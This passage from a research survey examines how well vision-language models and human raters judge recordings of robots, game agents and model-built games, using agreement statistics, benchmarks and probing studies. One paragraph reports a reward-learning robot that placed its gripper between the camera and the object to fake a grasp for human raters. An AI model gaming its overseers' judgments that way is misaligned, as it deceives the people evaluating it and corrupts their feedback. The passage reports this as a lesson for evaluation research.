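On crafting, which requires attention to small details, GPT-4o did worse than MiniCPM, an open model that scored 80. On mining, GPT-4o did no better than MineCLIP.

The test is also lenient because it leaves out the closest cases. The players could answer that two recordings were equally good or that both were bad, and the group dropped every pair with such an answer, leaving 236 pairs in which a person had picked a winner. The effect is clear for creativity. AutoEval picked the same winner as the players in every remaining pair, but its creativity ratings of single recordings correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings.

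People don't agree very closely on single recordings either. The correlation between two people was 0.69 for creativity and 0.83 for task progress. AutoEval reached 0.78 for task progress, so it comes close to human agreement on this stricter measure too, which is better evidence in its favour than the 91.5%. It also cost about an eighth as much as human labelling.

#### Thousands of small games

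In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) had 14 open models play 5,734 games by independent developers. The benchmark, PlaySuite, has too many different games for anyone to write a scoring program for each, so a small open VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, judges the play. It receives one frame per second from recordings of about five minutes.

The judge doesn't choose a score itself. It reports which of several events the video shows and when, and a fixed rule converts the events into one of five levels:

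| Level | What the video has to show |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | a victory or completion screen |
| 3, Substantial | a completed objective, or both a new area and a rising score |
| 2, Partial | a new area or a rising score |
| 1, Minimal | a game that responds to the player, with at least two different interactions |
| 0, None | none of these |

Six people rated 60 of the videos without knowing which model was playing. The judge was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. A larger Qwen model reached 91.6%.

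"Within one level" is a very lenient standard here because most of the players made almost no progress. On the larger of the two game collections, no model went beyond Minimal in more than 19.5% of its runs when it played without a record of its earlier moves. A judge that always answered "Minimal", without watching any video, would be within one level whenever the correct answer was None, Minimal or Partial, and so in more than 80% of those runs. The 60 test videos may have a different mix of levels, but the gap between this judge's score and human agreement is probably small.

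Varghese and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure that compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so a rater gets no credit for always giving the same answer. Here it measures disagreement as the squared distance between two levels, so large errors count most. Alpha was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the judge as a seventh rater. This small drop understates the difference between the judge and the people, because only 6 of the 21 possible pairs among seven raters include the judge. If the disagreement expected by chance stayed the same, those six pairs alone would have an alpha of about 0.56. By this measure, the judge is somewhat worse than a typical person.

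The choice of judge matters more than the main result suggests. Gemma-4-31B, a much larger model than Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with people on 82.5% of the individual events, slightly below Qwen's 84.4%. But it was within one level of people in only 77.3% of comparisons. The fixed rule may be the reason, because a judge that mistakes another screen for a victory puts the video at level 4 regardless of what else it shows.

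#### Ranking the models that build games

VLMs also judge games that other models have made. In *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents add new content to existing games, based on material such as a novel, a photograph or a film clip. One project recreates Hogwarts in Minecraft. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores each rubric item as 0, 0.5 or 1.

This judge gets much more than a video. The system replays a sequence of actions from the agent that built the content, takes screenshots and records the state of the game. A separate playtesting agent then explores the game for up to 40 actions to see whether an ordinary player would find the new content and could use it.

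Two people scored 40 of the finished games by the same rubrics. The judge's ranking of the six models that built the games was identical to theirs. Its scores for individual games had a correlation of 0.87 with the human scores and an average error of 8.8 points out of 100. It gave the same score as the people on 71% of rubric items.

An exact match in the ranking is less demanding than it sounds, because the models' average human scores ranged so widely, from 41.9 to 90.0, that a judge could make sizeable errors without changing the order. The judge's average for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 10 points too low, and the model kept third place by only 2.9 points. When Wu and colleagues gave the saved evidence to judges from three model families, each judge swapped one pair of neighbours in the ranking. The human raters also worked from the same gameplay evidence as the judge, so both could have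 missed a fault that the playtest missed.

The group measured how much each kind of evidence contributes:

| Evidence for the judge | Correlation with people | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game state only | 0.74 | 17.3 | −14.1 |
| Screenshots only | 0.85 | 10.7 | −7.3 |
| Game state and screenshots from the replay | 0.87 | 9.8 | −4.5 |
| All of this plus independent playtesting | 0.87 | 8.8 | −1.4 |

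The negative bias means that the judge was stricter than people, especially when it had little evidence. Playtesting and a final step that reconciles its results with those of the replay mostly made the judge less strict and did not improve the correlation.

### Does this one mechanic work?

In the *SWE-Game* benchmark (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build and repair games in Godot, a game engine, and the evaluators test most of the behaviour with code. *SWE-Game* explains that checking how a game looks is not enough to test it, since a platform game can display its spikes correctly and still let the player walk through them unharmed.

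To test the spikes, the code has to identify the player's character and the hazard, so every agent must label such objects in its game. The code can then move the character into the spikes, record the contact and check that the character loses health or has to start again. For longer stretches of play, the evaluators replay a series of key presses and also run the game with no key presses. If the game still reaches the goal, the agent gets no credit.

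Chen and colleagues compared these executable checks with a video judge on 100 games built by agents. People had labelled 12 required behaviours or pieces of content in each game as correct or defective.

| | Executable checks | Video judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items accepted (of 452) | 411 | 368 |
| Defects caught (of 748) | 705 | 564 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.6% | 78.4% |

Of the 552 items the video judge accepted, 184 were defective, so a third of its "correct" verdicts were wrong, compared with less than a tenth for the executable checks. Errors also add up over a game's 12 items. If they were independent, the video judge would get all 12 right in about 5% of games and the executable checks in about 42%.

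#### Why this is harder than judging progress

The gap between 90.4% in PlaySuite and 78.4% in SWE-Game means little by itself, because the benchmarks use different games, models and human labels. The judge in SWE-Game also has a harder task.

Judging play from video is difficult largely because the video may not contain the evidence. Varghese and colleagues chose events that a viewer can see, and a victory screen usually stays up long enough to appear in several frames. But a character may touch a spike for only a fraction of a second, and the loss of health may show only in a small counter. If the character never touches the spikes, the video contains no evidence of what they do, and a judge can only guess from how such games usually work. With an executable check, the evaluator can make the contact happen. In the instructions for their visual judge, Chen and colleagues warn that footage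 can't establish certain things, including collisions out of view and the exact delay after a key press.

Coarse scores and averages also hide errors that matter when checking a single mechanic. In PlaySuite, a judge that mistakes Minimal progress for Partial still counts as agreeing. In GameAnything, the judge was off by 8.8 points on a typical game, but its average for each model was off by only about 3 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the spikes work in one game.

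Access to the game's state doesn't solve the problem by itself. In GameAnything, the judge did worst when it had only the state. That state was a general record of the game, whereas each check in SWE-Game tests a specific behaviour. Many of GameAnything's rubric items also concern appearance, and a list of positions and inventory items is poor evidence of whether a castle looks like the one in the book.

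The visual judge in SWE-Game did well at rating appearance. On 200 gameplay clips, its scores for visual quality had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings. The average error was 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated scores for the same clip varied little. The evidence for visual quality is all on the screen, so the judge doesn't have to infer hidden rules. But when quality varies widely, as it probably does among games built by models of very different ability, the correlation can be high even if the judge often ranks two games of similar quality in the wrong order.

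Executable checks missed 43 defects in this test, and someone has to write new checks for each game. Like the success-checking code in OMNI-EPIC, they also need access to the program's internal state. Chen and colleagues use both methods to score games built by agents. A VLM's score for presentation makes up 15% of the total, and the other 85% comes mainly from checks on how the game behaves and what it contains.

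## How reliable are the human judges?

People disagree about what a recording shows, and sometimes they all agree but are wrong. Whether a model has reached "human level" therefore depends on who the humans were, what they saw and how closely they agreed.

### How closely people agree

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same recordings independently give the same verdict. The simplest measure is the share of identical verdicts, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the recordings were. Krippendorff's alpha, which Varghese and colleagues used for PlaySuite, takes the variety into account. Suppose two people rate four recordings on PlaySuite's scale from 0 to 4:

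| Recordings | Rater A | Rater B | Same score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.82 |
| Nearly alike | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |

The average squared difference between raters' scores for the same recording is 0.25 in both rows. For two scores drawn at random from the same row, it would be 1.39 for the varied recordings and 0.25 for the others. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/1.39 = 0.82 for the varied recordings and 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0 for the others. An alpha of 0 means the scores provide no evidence that the raters can tell those recordings apart.

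The alpha of 0.624 among PlaySuite's six annotators limits how well any judge can agree with them. To estimate the limit, suppose that each score is the sum of a common value, which the average of very many raters would approach, and a personal error. If the errors are independent and equally large for everyone, then

α ≈ variance of the common value / (variance of the common value + variance of the personal errors)

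About 62% of the variation in the annotators' scores would then come from the recordings and 38% from personal error. A perfect judge, one that always returned the common value, would have a correlation of √0.624 ≈ 0.79 with a single annotator because of that annotator's personal error. Two annotators would have a correlation of about 0.62 with each other. Averaging cancels much of the personal error, so the perfect judge's correlation with the mean of all six would be about 0.95.

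A judge can agree with individual people more closely than they agree with each other, so one that only matches human agreement may still have room to improve. The highest possible score also depends on whether the reference is one person's label or the combined verdict of several, as in Du and colleagues' household study. A model's score against a majority vote is therefore not directly comparable with the agreement between two individuals.

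The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If a camera angle misleads all six annotators in the same way, their shared mistake becomes part of the "common value", and alpha goes up.

### Three things a judge can agree with

A benchmark can compare a judge's verdict with the true outcome, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. It can use a verdict from someone who was with the robot or from someone who saw only the video. The person with the robot can lean over to look into the hole or hear the peg click into place, while the viewer has to rely on what the camera recorded.

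The main benchmarks mix these yardsticks, sometimes within a single average:

| Recordings | Source of the label | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| FailBench: two simulated datasets (600 clips) | the simulator's own test of the goal | true outcome |
| FailBench: RH20T, ArmnetBench and RoboArena (700 clips) | the operator or evaluator who ran the trial | on-site verdict |
| RoboRewardBench: RoboArena (1,000 clips) | an evaluator, then an annotator with the video | on-site verdict, filtered by a video verdict |
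| RoboRewardBench: all other datasets (1,831 clips) | the way the group made the example, then an annotator with the video | constructed label, filtered by a video verdict |
| PlaySuite's validation set (60 clips) | six people with the video | video verdict |

For the other 897 clips in FailBench, some labels come from written descriptions of the failure, others come from edits that turned a success into a failure, and one dataset has no documented labelling procedure.

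Even the "true outcome" label depends on how success is defined. In OMNI-EPIC, people agreed with the success-checking code only 72.7% of the time, although the code could read the simulator's state. In BotFails, one of FailBench's sources, annotators marked anomalies frame by frame. Navasardyan and colleagues count an attempt as failed if any frame is marked. A robot that fumbles, recovers and finishes the task could therefore count as a failure, even though the judge is asked whether the task succeeded.

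#### What this means for the gap

When the reference is the true outcome or an on-site verdict, a model's errors have two sources. The video may not contain the evidence, in which case a person would have trouble too, or the model may miss evidence that a person would see. If *m* is the model's score and *h* is the score of a person given the same images, then

1 − *m* = (1 − *h*) + (*h* − *m*)

Measuring the gap between people and models requires scores for both. FailBench tests 13 models but no human viewers, so human accuracy on its clips is unknown. The best model has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which would be 20 points behind people if they scored 0.97 on these clips, but only 5 points behind if they scored 0.82.

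This matters most on the assembly tasks, where no model scored above 0.60. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, which might have settled some of these cases, but the models received only images and the instruction. The low scores show that these models can't be trusted to judge assembly from video, but a person watching the same video might not do much better.

Removing unclear clips makes a judge look better than it would be in everyday use. For instance, the 93% to 94% agreement with Chen's labeller covers only the videos whose outcome the labeller could tell. Some of the test examples that Lee and colleagues discarded had the wrong score, but others were probably ones that reasonable people would score differently.

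Each example in RoboRewardBench had only one annotator, so the models can't be compared with the level of agreement between humans. The annotator also saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation of why it was right, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful score. GPT-5 mini had already checked the constructed examples, and the ones it rejected were removed. This may have helped GPT-5 mini on the benchmark, where it came second, ahead of GPT-5. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena recordings, which human evaluators scored.

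RoboGaze avoids most of these problems. Its clips are generated, so nothing happened outside the video for viewers to miss, and it scores people against each other with the same metric it uses for models. The remaining gap of about eight points is therefore better evidence of a difference between people and models than a larger shortfall against on-site labels.

### Where human judges fail

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of clips, and trained agents to earn its reward. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one in a pair.

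The group assumed that raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. In its model, a rater answers at random 10% of the time:

P(rater prefers A) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))) + 0.1 × ½

Here *R* is the total predicted reward of a clip. The probability never exceeds 95%, however much better A is, so one careless answer can't distort the reward model too badly.

This works for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not for mistakes that raters make every time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an article about this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video. The raters couldn't judge depth from that angle. Adding more raters would not have helped, since they would all have seen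 the same misleading picture and might have agreed perfectly. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

The grasping robot shows that people judging a video can all agree and be wrong, and that training can lead an agent to behaviour that misleads them. This is only one example, and the article doesn't report how often this happened.

#### A game agent that passed as human

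People can also fail to tell a program from a human player. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, used the same 3D game as Devlin and colleagues' Navigation Turing Test. They saw in recordings that two earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They then trained a new agent with penalties for all three faults and let it turn in smaller steps. The new agent and the earlier ones all learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds, so their skill didn't reveal that they were programs.

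Each judge saw six pairs of videos, with one video of a person and one of an agent in each pair, and chose which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world". An answer was correct if the judge chose the video of the person.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, game data only | 50 | 0.83 | 2.17 |
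| Earlier agent, game data and images | 50 | 0.83 | 1.92 |
| New agent | 92 | 0.50 | 2.17 |

The typical judge judged five out of six pairs correctly with the earlier agents and three out of six with the new one, which is no better than guessing. Under the group's criterion, an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy includes 0.5, and only the new agent passed.

The judges felt about as certain when guessing between the new agent and a person as when they correctly picked out one of the earlier agents, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Similarly, the models' uncertainty in VISOR had little correlation with whether they were right.

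The test is less strict than it sounds because, with only six pairs per judge, the median can't reveal a small advantage. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the expected median would still be three out of six. All 92 judges also saw the same six pairs, so the result may depend partly on which recordings were in those pairs. The result does show that a few changes to how an agent moves can remove most of what people use to recognise it. When the judges explained their choices, they often mentioned smooth movement, a clear goal and avoiding collisions, and the new agent's training had directly targeted two of these.

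### What people get from very short clips

People are unreliable when the video hides the evidence or the cues are misleading, but they can be very good when the evidence is present but faint. *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?* (Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman, 2021) looked for the smallest clips in which people could still recognise an action such as rowing or mopping.

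They started with a region of 50 by 50 pixels in two to five frames of an ordinary video. At each step they cut off a corner, lowered the resolution or removed a frame, then asked 30 people to describe the object and the action. A clip counted as recognisable if more than half of them got both right. The search stopped at a "minimal video", a recognisable clip that became unrecognisable after any further reduction.

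The 20 minimal videos had two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels on average. The original videos averaged 175 frames of 320 by 240 pixels.

| Version | Share of people who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Original video | 0.94 |
| Minimal video | 0.71 |
| Smaller or less sharp | 0.29 |
| One frame removed | 0.16 |

Some drop is inevitable, because minimal videos are defined as those whose recognition rate falls below 50% when they are reduced. But removing a frame lowered recognition to 16%, well below that threshold. The two frames usually looked very similar, so the second added little except motion. People seem to combine shape and motion when neither would be enough alone. Viewers of the minimal videos could also name small parts of the picture, such as an arm or a stick, but had trouble doing so in the reduced versions.

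The neural networks behaved differently from people. For one typical minimal video, 75% of people named the right action, but that action wasn't among the network's top ten answers. Ben-Yosef and colleagues then trained a network to recognise minimal videos of rowing. It did well on most test clips, but it scored 30 clips of other things higher than most of the rowing clips. None of those 30 confused people. When the group removed a frame or part of the picture, the network's scores also fell much less than human recognition did.

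The experiment is better evidence about people than about current VLMs, because the networks it tested used designs from the mid-2010s and current models may not have the same weakness. Two tiny frames can be enough for people if they show the right motion.

#### Position and direction in three dimensions

The raters of the grasping robot couldn't see depth, which also seems important when people judge how others interact. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) used 250 silent three-second clips of two people in everyday situations. At least ten people had rated each clip on five questions, such as whether the two were facing each other.

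The researchers tested how well the internal representations of more than 350 vision networks could predict the average ratings. For comparison, they used software to estimate the 3D position of 45 points on each person's body. They reduced these points to 12 numbers that give the two people's positions and facing directions in three dimensions. The 12 numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as all the body points, with an average correlation only 0.03 lower. Without depth, the average correlation was 0.29 lower.

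Adding the 12 numbers to a network's own representation improved most networks:

| Human rating | Networks that the 3D body points beat | Average gain in correlation from the 12 numbers | Networks that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | 99% | 0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 76% | 0.15 | 92% |
| Distance between the people | 74% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Acting together physically | 98% | 0.08 | 66% |
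| Size of the scene | 93% | 0.06 | 92% |

These gains mean that most of the networks lack this information or hold it in a form that a linear prediction can't use. Even the internal representations of the network that estimates the body points predicted the ratings worse than the average network's did, although its output predicted them well.

The study shows that these 12 numbers carry much of the information behind people's ratings, but it doesn't prove that people rely on them. Qin and Isik also averaged the positions over all the frames of a clip, which removes motion. Judging whether a robot spilled something or dropped a cup would probably require more than these averaged positions.

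### Training models on human judgements of similarity

If video models organise what they see differently from people, training on human judgements might bring them closer. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tried this with 250 three-second clips of two people. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 answers.

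Each answer implies that the other two clips, A and B, are more alike than A and the odd one out, C. The training penalises a model that places them otherwise:

loss = max(0, *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + 0.2)

Here *d* is the distance between two clips in the model's representation, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The loss is zero once C is at least 0.2 further from A than B is. A second term pushes the overall pattern of distances between clips towards the human pattern. The researchers adjusted less than 2% of each model's parameters. They trained on 200 clips and tested on the other 50.

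| Model | Variance in human similarity explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder, before training | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 trained to match the similarity of written captions | 0.123 |
| Best language model, given the captions and no video | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after training on human judgements | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on human judgements | 0.172 |
| Estimated limit from human consistency | 0.213 |

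After training, V-JEPA 2.1 explains almost three times as much of the variance as it did before and reaches 78% of the limit. Training on captions helped less, so the human answers seem to contain visual information that the captions leave out. The limit is low partly because the test set is small. Its 368 triplets cover 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs of clips. More answers per pair would reduce the effect of random variation and probably raise the limit, which could make the remaining gap look larger.

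A more demanding test used animations of two geometric shapes that interact like people, with no faces or bodies. Garcia and Isik kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on 400 of these animations. On 100 others, the classifier's accuracy was 55% with the original encoder and 81% with the one trained on human judgements, close to the average human agreement of about 83%. This second encoder had therefore learned something more general than which of the original clips look alike. It also got slightly better at recognising ordinary actions.

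The participants all came through one US university's recruitment platform and were 19.5 years old on average, so other groups may judge similarity differently. The training target also averages over individual differences. Judging how similar social scenes are is different from judging whether a robot did its task, so the study leaves open whether this kind of training would make a better video judge.

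## Do the models perceive motion and the order of events?

VLMs often fail to perceive motion and the order of events, even when the frames they receive contain the evidence. Sampling only a few frames from a video hides short events from any human or model judging it. But VLMs also miss changes of order and direction that the frames do show, and in some models the information is present internally but doesn't appear in the answer. Training on the specific skill closes much of this gap. One model trained this way beats people at it, though its gains on broader tests are small.

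### What falls between the frames

Suppose a judge receives 32 frames from a 60-second rollout, one from the middle of each of 32 equal stretches. The frames are then 60/32 ≈ 1.9 seconds apart. If a gripper touches a bowl for 0.2 seconds, at a moment unrelated to the sampling, the chance that some frame shows the contact is

P(event appears) = event length × number of frames / video length = 0.2 × 32 / 60 ≈ 0.11

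or about one in nine. With eight frames it is about one in 37. (The formula holds as long as the event is no longer than the gap between frames.)

| Frames from a 60-second video | Gap between frames | Chance of showing a 0.2-second event | Chance of showing a 1-second event | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 s | 3% | 13% | 1,024 |
| 32 | 1.9 s | 11% | 53% | 4,096 |
| 600 | 0.1 s | 100% | 100% | 76,800 |

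The last column assumes Qwen3-VL's 256 tokens for every two frames of 512 by 512 pixels.

A single frame is also weak evidence of motion. A gripper just above a cup may be about to grasp it or may have just let go. To tell which from the event itself, a judge needs at least two frames of it. When frames are 1.9 seconds apart, an event shorter than that can appear in at most one. Guaranteeing two frames of a 0.2-second event takes ten frames per second, which is why the table lists 600 frames.

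How much this matters depends on whether the event leaves a trace. Spilled nuts stay on the table, so a frame from ten seconds later still shows the failure. This is probably why the models of autumn 2026 could correctly judge from four stills whether one robot arm had succeeded more than nine times in ten. A light collision may leave no trace, and a failed grasp leaves none if the robot tries again and succeeds.

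### When the frames do show the order

If sampling were the only problem, models would do well on short clips with closely spaced frames. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing one property of a video at a time. Its most informative test cuts a 5.1-second clip into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in its original place. The shuffled clip keeps every frame, and only the order is wrong. A model scores the two clips separately and is correct if it gives the original a higher score.

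The group tested nine reward models for generated video, including VideoReward and PickScore, and two general VLMs. In a second test it froze frames to make the motion stutter, and in a third it used a smaller video generator to produce the clip from the same prompt.

| Change to the clip | People | VideoReward | PickScore | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the wrong order | 100% | 60.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
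| Stuttering motion | 93% | 71.6% | 54.2% | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Smaller generator | 98% | 77.9% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 82.6% |

VideoReward was the best of the nine reward models on shuffled clips, where chance is 50%. PickScore rates each frame separately, so it cannot detect their order, yet it had the highest score of all eleven models in the test with the smaller generator. A model can evidently be good at rating how a video looks without using information about time.

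The two general VLMs received eight frames per clip, roughly one every 0.7 seconds. Each segment lasts 0.85 seconds, so every segment appeared in at least one frame. Going from four frames to as many as each model could take, up to 48, raised average accuracy on shuffled clips by only 1.5 points. But VideoReward gained 16.9 points and reached 66.1%, the highest score of any model, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points. On stuttering clips, all three gained at least 16 points, which makes sense because a repeated frame is easy to spot when the frames are close together.

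These clips are generated rather than recorded from agents, and the group picked the ones with the most motion. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, since the raters saw both clips of a pair and judged motion specifically. They rated only 45 pairs for each change. A shuffled clip also contains jumps wherever two segments don't fit together, so a viewer can reject it without working out what happened first. That makes the models' low scores more surprising, but it also means a high score wouldn't prove that a model understands order.

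Developers can't rely on the usual benchmark rankings to find a judge that is sensitive to order. Li and colleagues compared the reward models' results on shuffled clips with their results on five published benchmarks, two of which test temporal understanding. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and with nine models, none was distinguishable from zero.

#### Strange pictures and strange sequences

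The REVEAL benchmark compares how well models detect errors in time and errors in appearance. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) altered videos of people at home. They created spatial anomalies by adding a colour tint, visual noise or an out-of-place object such as a car. They created temporal anomalies by shuffling five seconds of frames, cutting out eight to ten seconds, mixing in another scene or playing the video backwards. They asked each model to describe the video, then to say whether anything was anomalous, and then asked about the kind of anomaly they had added. GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and partial detection counted as correct.

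| | Spatial anomalies detected | Temporal anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matches people on spatial anomalies but misses more than two thirds of the temporal ones. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the model with ten times as many parameters found almost three times as many spatial anomalies but no more temporal ones. Some of the misses may be cuts that a model didn't report because cuts are normal in edited video. That doesn't explain why neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported anything odd in one of the group's examples, a reversed video of someone pouring water into a cup.

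A test with cooking videos makes the likely mechanism clearer. The group rearranged the steps, so that someone might serve the dish before cutting the vegetables, and asked which step came first, which came last or what the order was. One of the four options matched the usual order. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 16.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that far below chance means that something drew the model to a wrong answer, probably the usual order of the steps. Across these videos and others that were blank or unrelated to the question, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were the answer that fits the usual order, compared with 2.6% of people's errors.

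Models also fill in missing steps. Sethuraman and colleagues cut an action out of 100 videos and asked for a description of only what was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro added nothing in 38% of cases and people added nothing in 78%, so people fill in steps too. This is a problem for a video judge. If one frame shows a robot reaching for a cup and a later one shows a cup on the shelf, the judge may infer a clean lift that never happened.

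#### Combining evidence from several frames

In its most direct test of whether models can combine frames, the group cut a picture into quarters and asked about something that no single quarter shows, such as how an object in one corner relates to an object in another. The model received the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid.

| | One after another | In a grid |
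|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

The models had trouble combining what they saw across time, even though no information was lost between frames and the grid scores show that they could handle much of the content. A judge faces a version of this problem whenever it has to compare where an object was with where it is now.

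### Where does the information get lost?

Information about time could get lost in the encoder, in the language model, or in the projector, the small network that connects them. If the encoder never captures it, no change to the language model will supply it.

Researchers often look for it with linear probes. They run a model, with its parameters fixed, on videos whose labels they know, for example half playing forwards and half backwards. At some stage of the model they record a vector *x*, and they fit a classifier to it:

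P(forwards) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Only the weights *w* and the constant *b* change during this training. If the classifier does better than chance on new videos, then *x* contains information about direction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the researchers added the classifier. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model may still contain the information in a more complicated form or in a vector that nobody probed.

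Three groups have probed video models for motion or the direction of time, with results that look contradictory:

- Sethuraman and colleagues used 1,300 videos and their reversed copies. REVEAL covers 12 models, but probing requires access to a model's internals, so these probes cover only Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
- Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, also asked whether a video plays forwards or backwards. They compared encoders that handle frames mostly one at a time, such as Qwen2.5-VL's, with encoders designed to model change between frames, such as V-JEPA and InternVideo2.
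- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way Did It Move?*, used a simpler task, a coloured shape that moves left, right, up or down across a plain background. (This is a different group from the one behind RoboReward.)

| Study | Model | Chance | Probe at the encoder | Probe in the language model | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethuraman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 73.1% | 66–68% early, 51–53% late | |
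| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 50.7% | | 49.3% |
| Han and colleagues | InternVideo2, before training with text | 50% | 81.1% | | |
| Han and colleagues | InternVideo2, after training with text | 50% | 49.5% | | 50.0% |
| *Which Way Did It Move?* | LLaVA-Video-7B | 25% | 99.8% | 95–98% | 27.6% |

#### Two results for the same encoder

The results in the first two rows conflict on whether Qwen2.5-VL's encoder captures the direction of time. Both the videos and the probes differ, but the difference in probes probably explains more of the conflict. Han and colleagues used an attentive probe, which takes a learned weighted average of all the encoder's vectors and passes the result to a small network. This average is the same whatever order the vectors are in. If an encoder handled every frame separately and didn't mark its position, a reversed video would produce the same vectors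 in the opposite order, so this probe could not do better than 50%.

Sethuraman and colleagues measured no attention between frames in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, and found that the step that merges neighbouring frames does little more than average them. Their probe, however, received the encoder's vectors in order, with a fixed place for each moment, so it could learn to compare an early frame with a late one and detect, for instance, that a cup is fuller at the start than at the end. The probe's score of 73.1% therefore shows that the encoder's output often contains enough information to work out the direction, but not that the encoder has already worked it out. The language model may still have to do most of that work.

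In REVEAL's probes, the signal then seems to fade inside the language model, from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18. But these probes use only the last visual token, which comes before the question in the prompt. Earlier tokens could still hold the information, and the language model can attend to them when it answers.

Camera motion gave a different pattern, because the encoder held little information about it for later stages to lose. When the same group probed for zooming and panning, accuracy was 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% at later stages, with chance at 25%. The models' answers are consistent with this. In a six-way choice, none of the eight models in that test named the camera's movement correctly more than 24.3% of the time, while people scored 98%.

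#### How the connection to language can destroy it

Encoders designed for video did far better. With the best one that Han and colleagues tried, a version of V-JEPA, a probe could tell forwards from backwards 88.8% of the time, close to the 89.2% that people score on these three-second clips. But InternVideo2 lost this ability in its last layers after a second stage of training that taught it to match videos with text, though probes on its middle layers still worked. A plausible reason is that captions rarely depend on which way a video plays, so training an encoder to match them does little to keep that information accessible.

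The projector can also lose information about the order of events. Some VLMs use a Q-Former, a network with a fixed set of learned queries that gather information from the encoder's output. A VLM with a Q-Former stayed at chance after training on forward and backward videos, even with the good version of InternVideo2. Replacing the Q-Former with a simple two-layer network that kept all 16 time steps separate raised accuracy to 92.0% with 256 visual tokens and 95.1% with 1,024. Merging neighbouring time steps to save tokens lowered the 256-token version's accuracy to 78.8%.

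With this simpler projector and more training data, a language model reached 82.6% using the version of InternVideo2 on which the probe had scored at chance. A chance-level probe score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from a model's output.

#### When the model has the answer and doesn't give it

In the last row of the table, LLaVA-Video's answers about a moving shape were barely better than chance, but a probe could read the shape's direction almost perfectly at every stage. The probe's 99.8% accuracy at the encoder might again come from the probe itself comparing positions across frames. But the probe also reached 95.3% at the token from which the model produces its answer. That token is a single vector, so the model must already have compared the frames by then.

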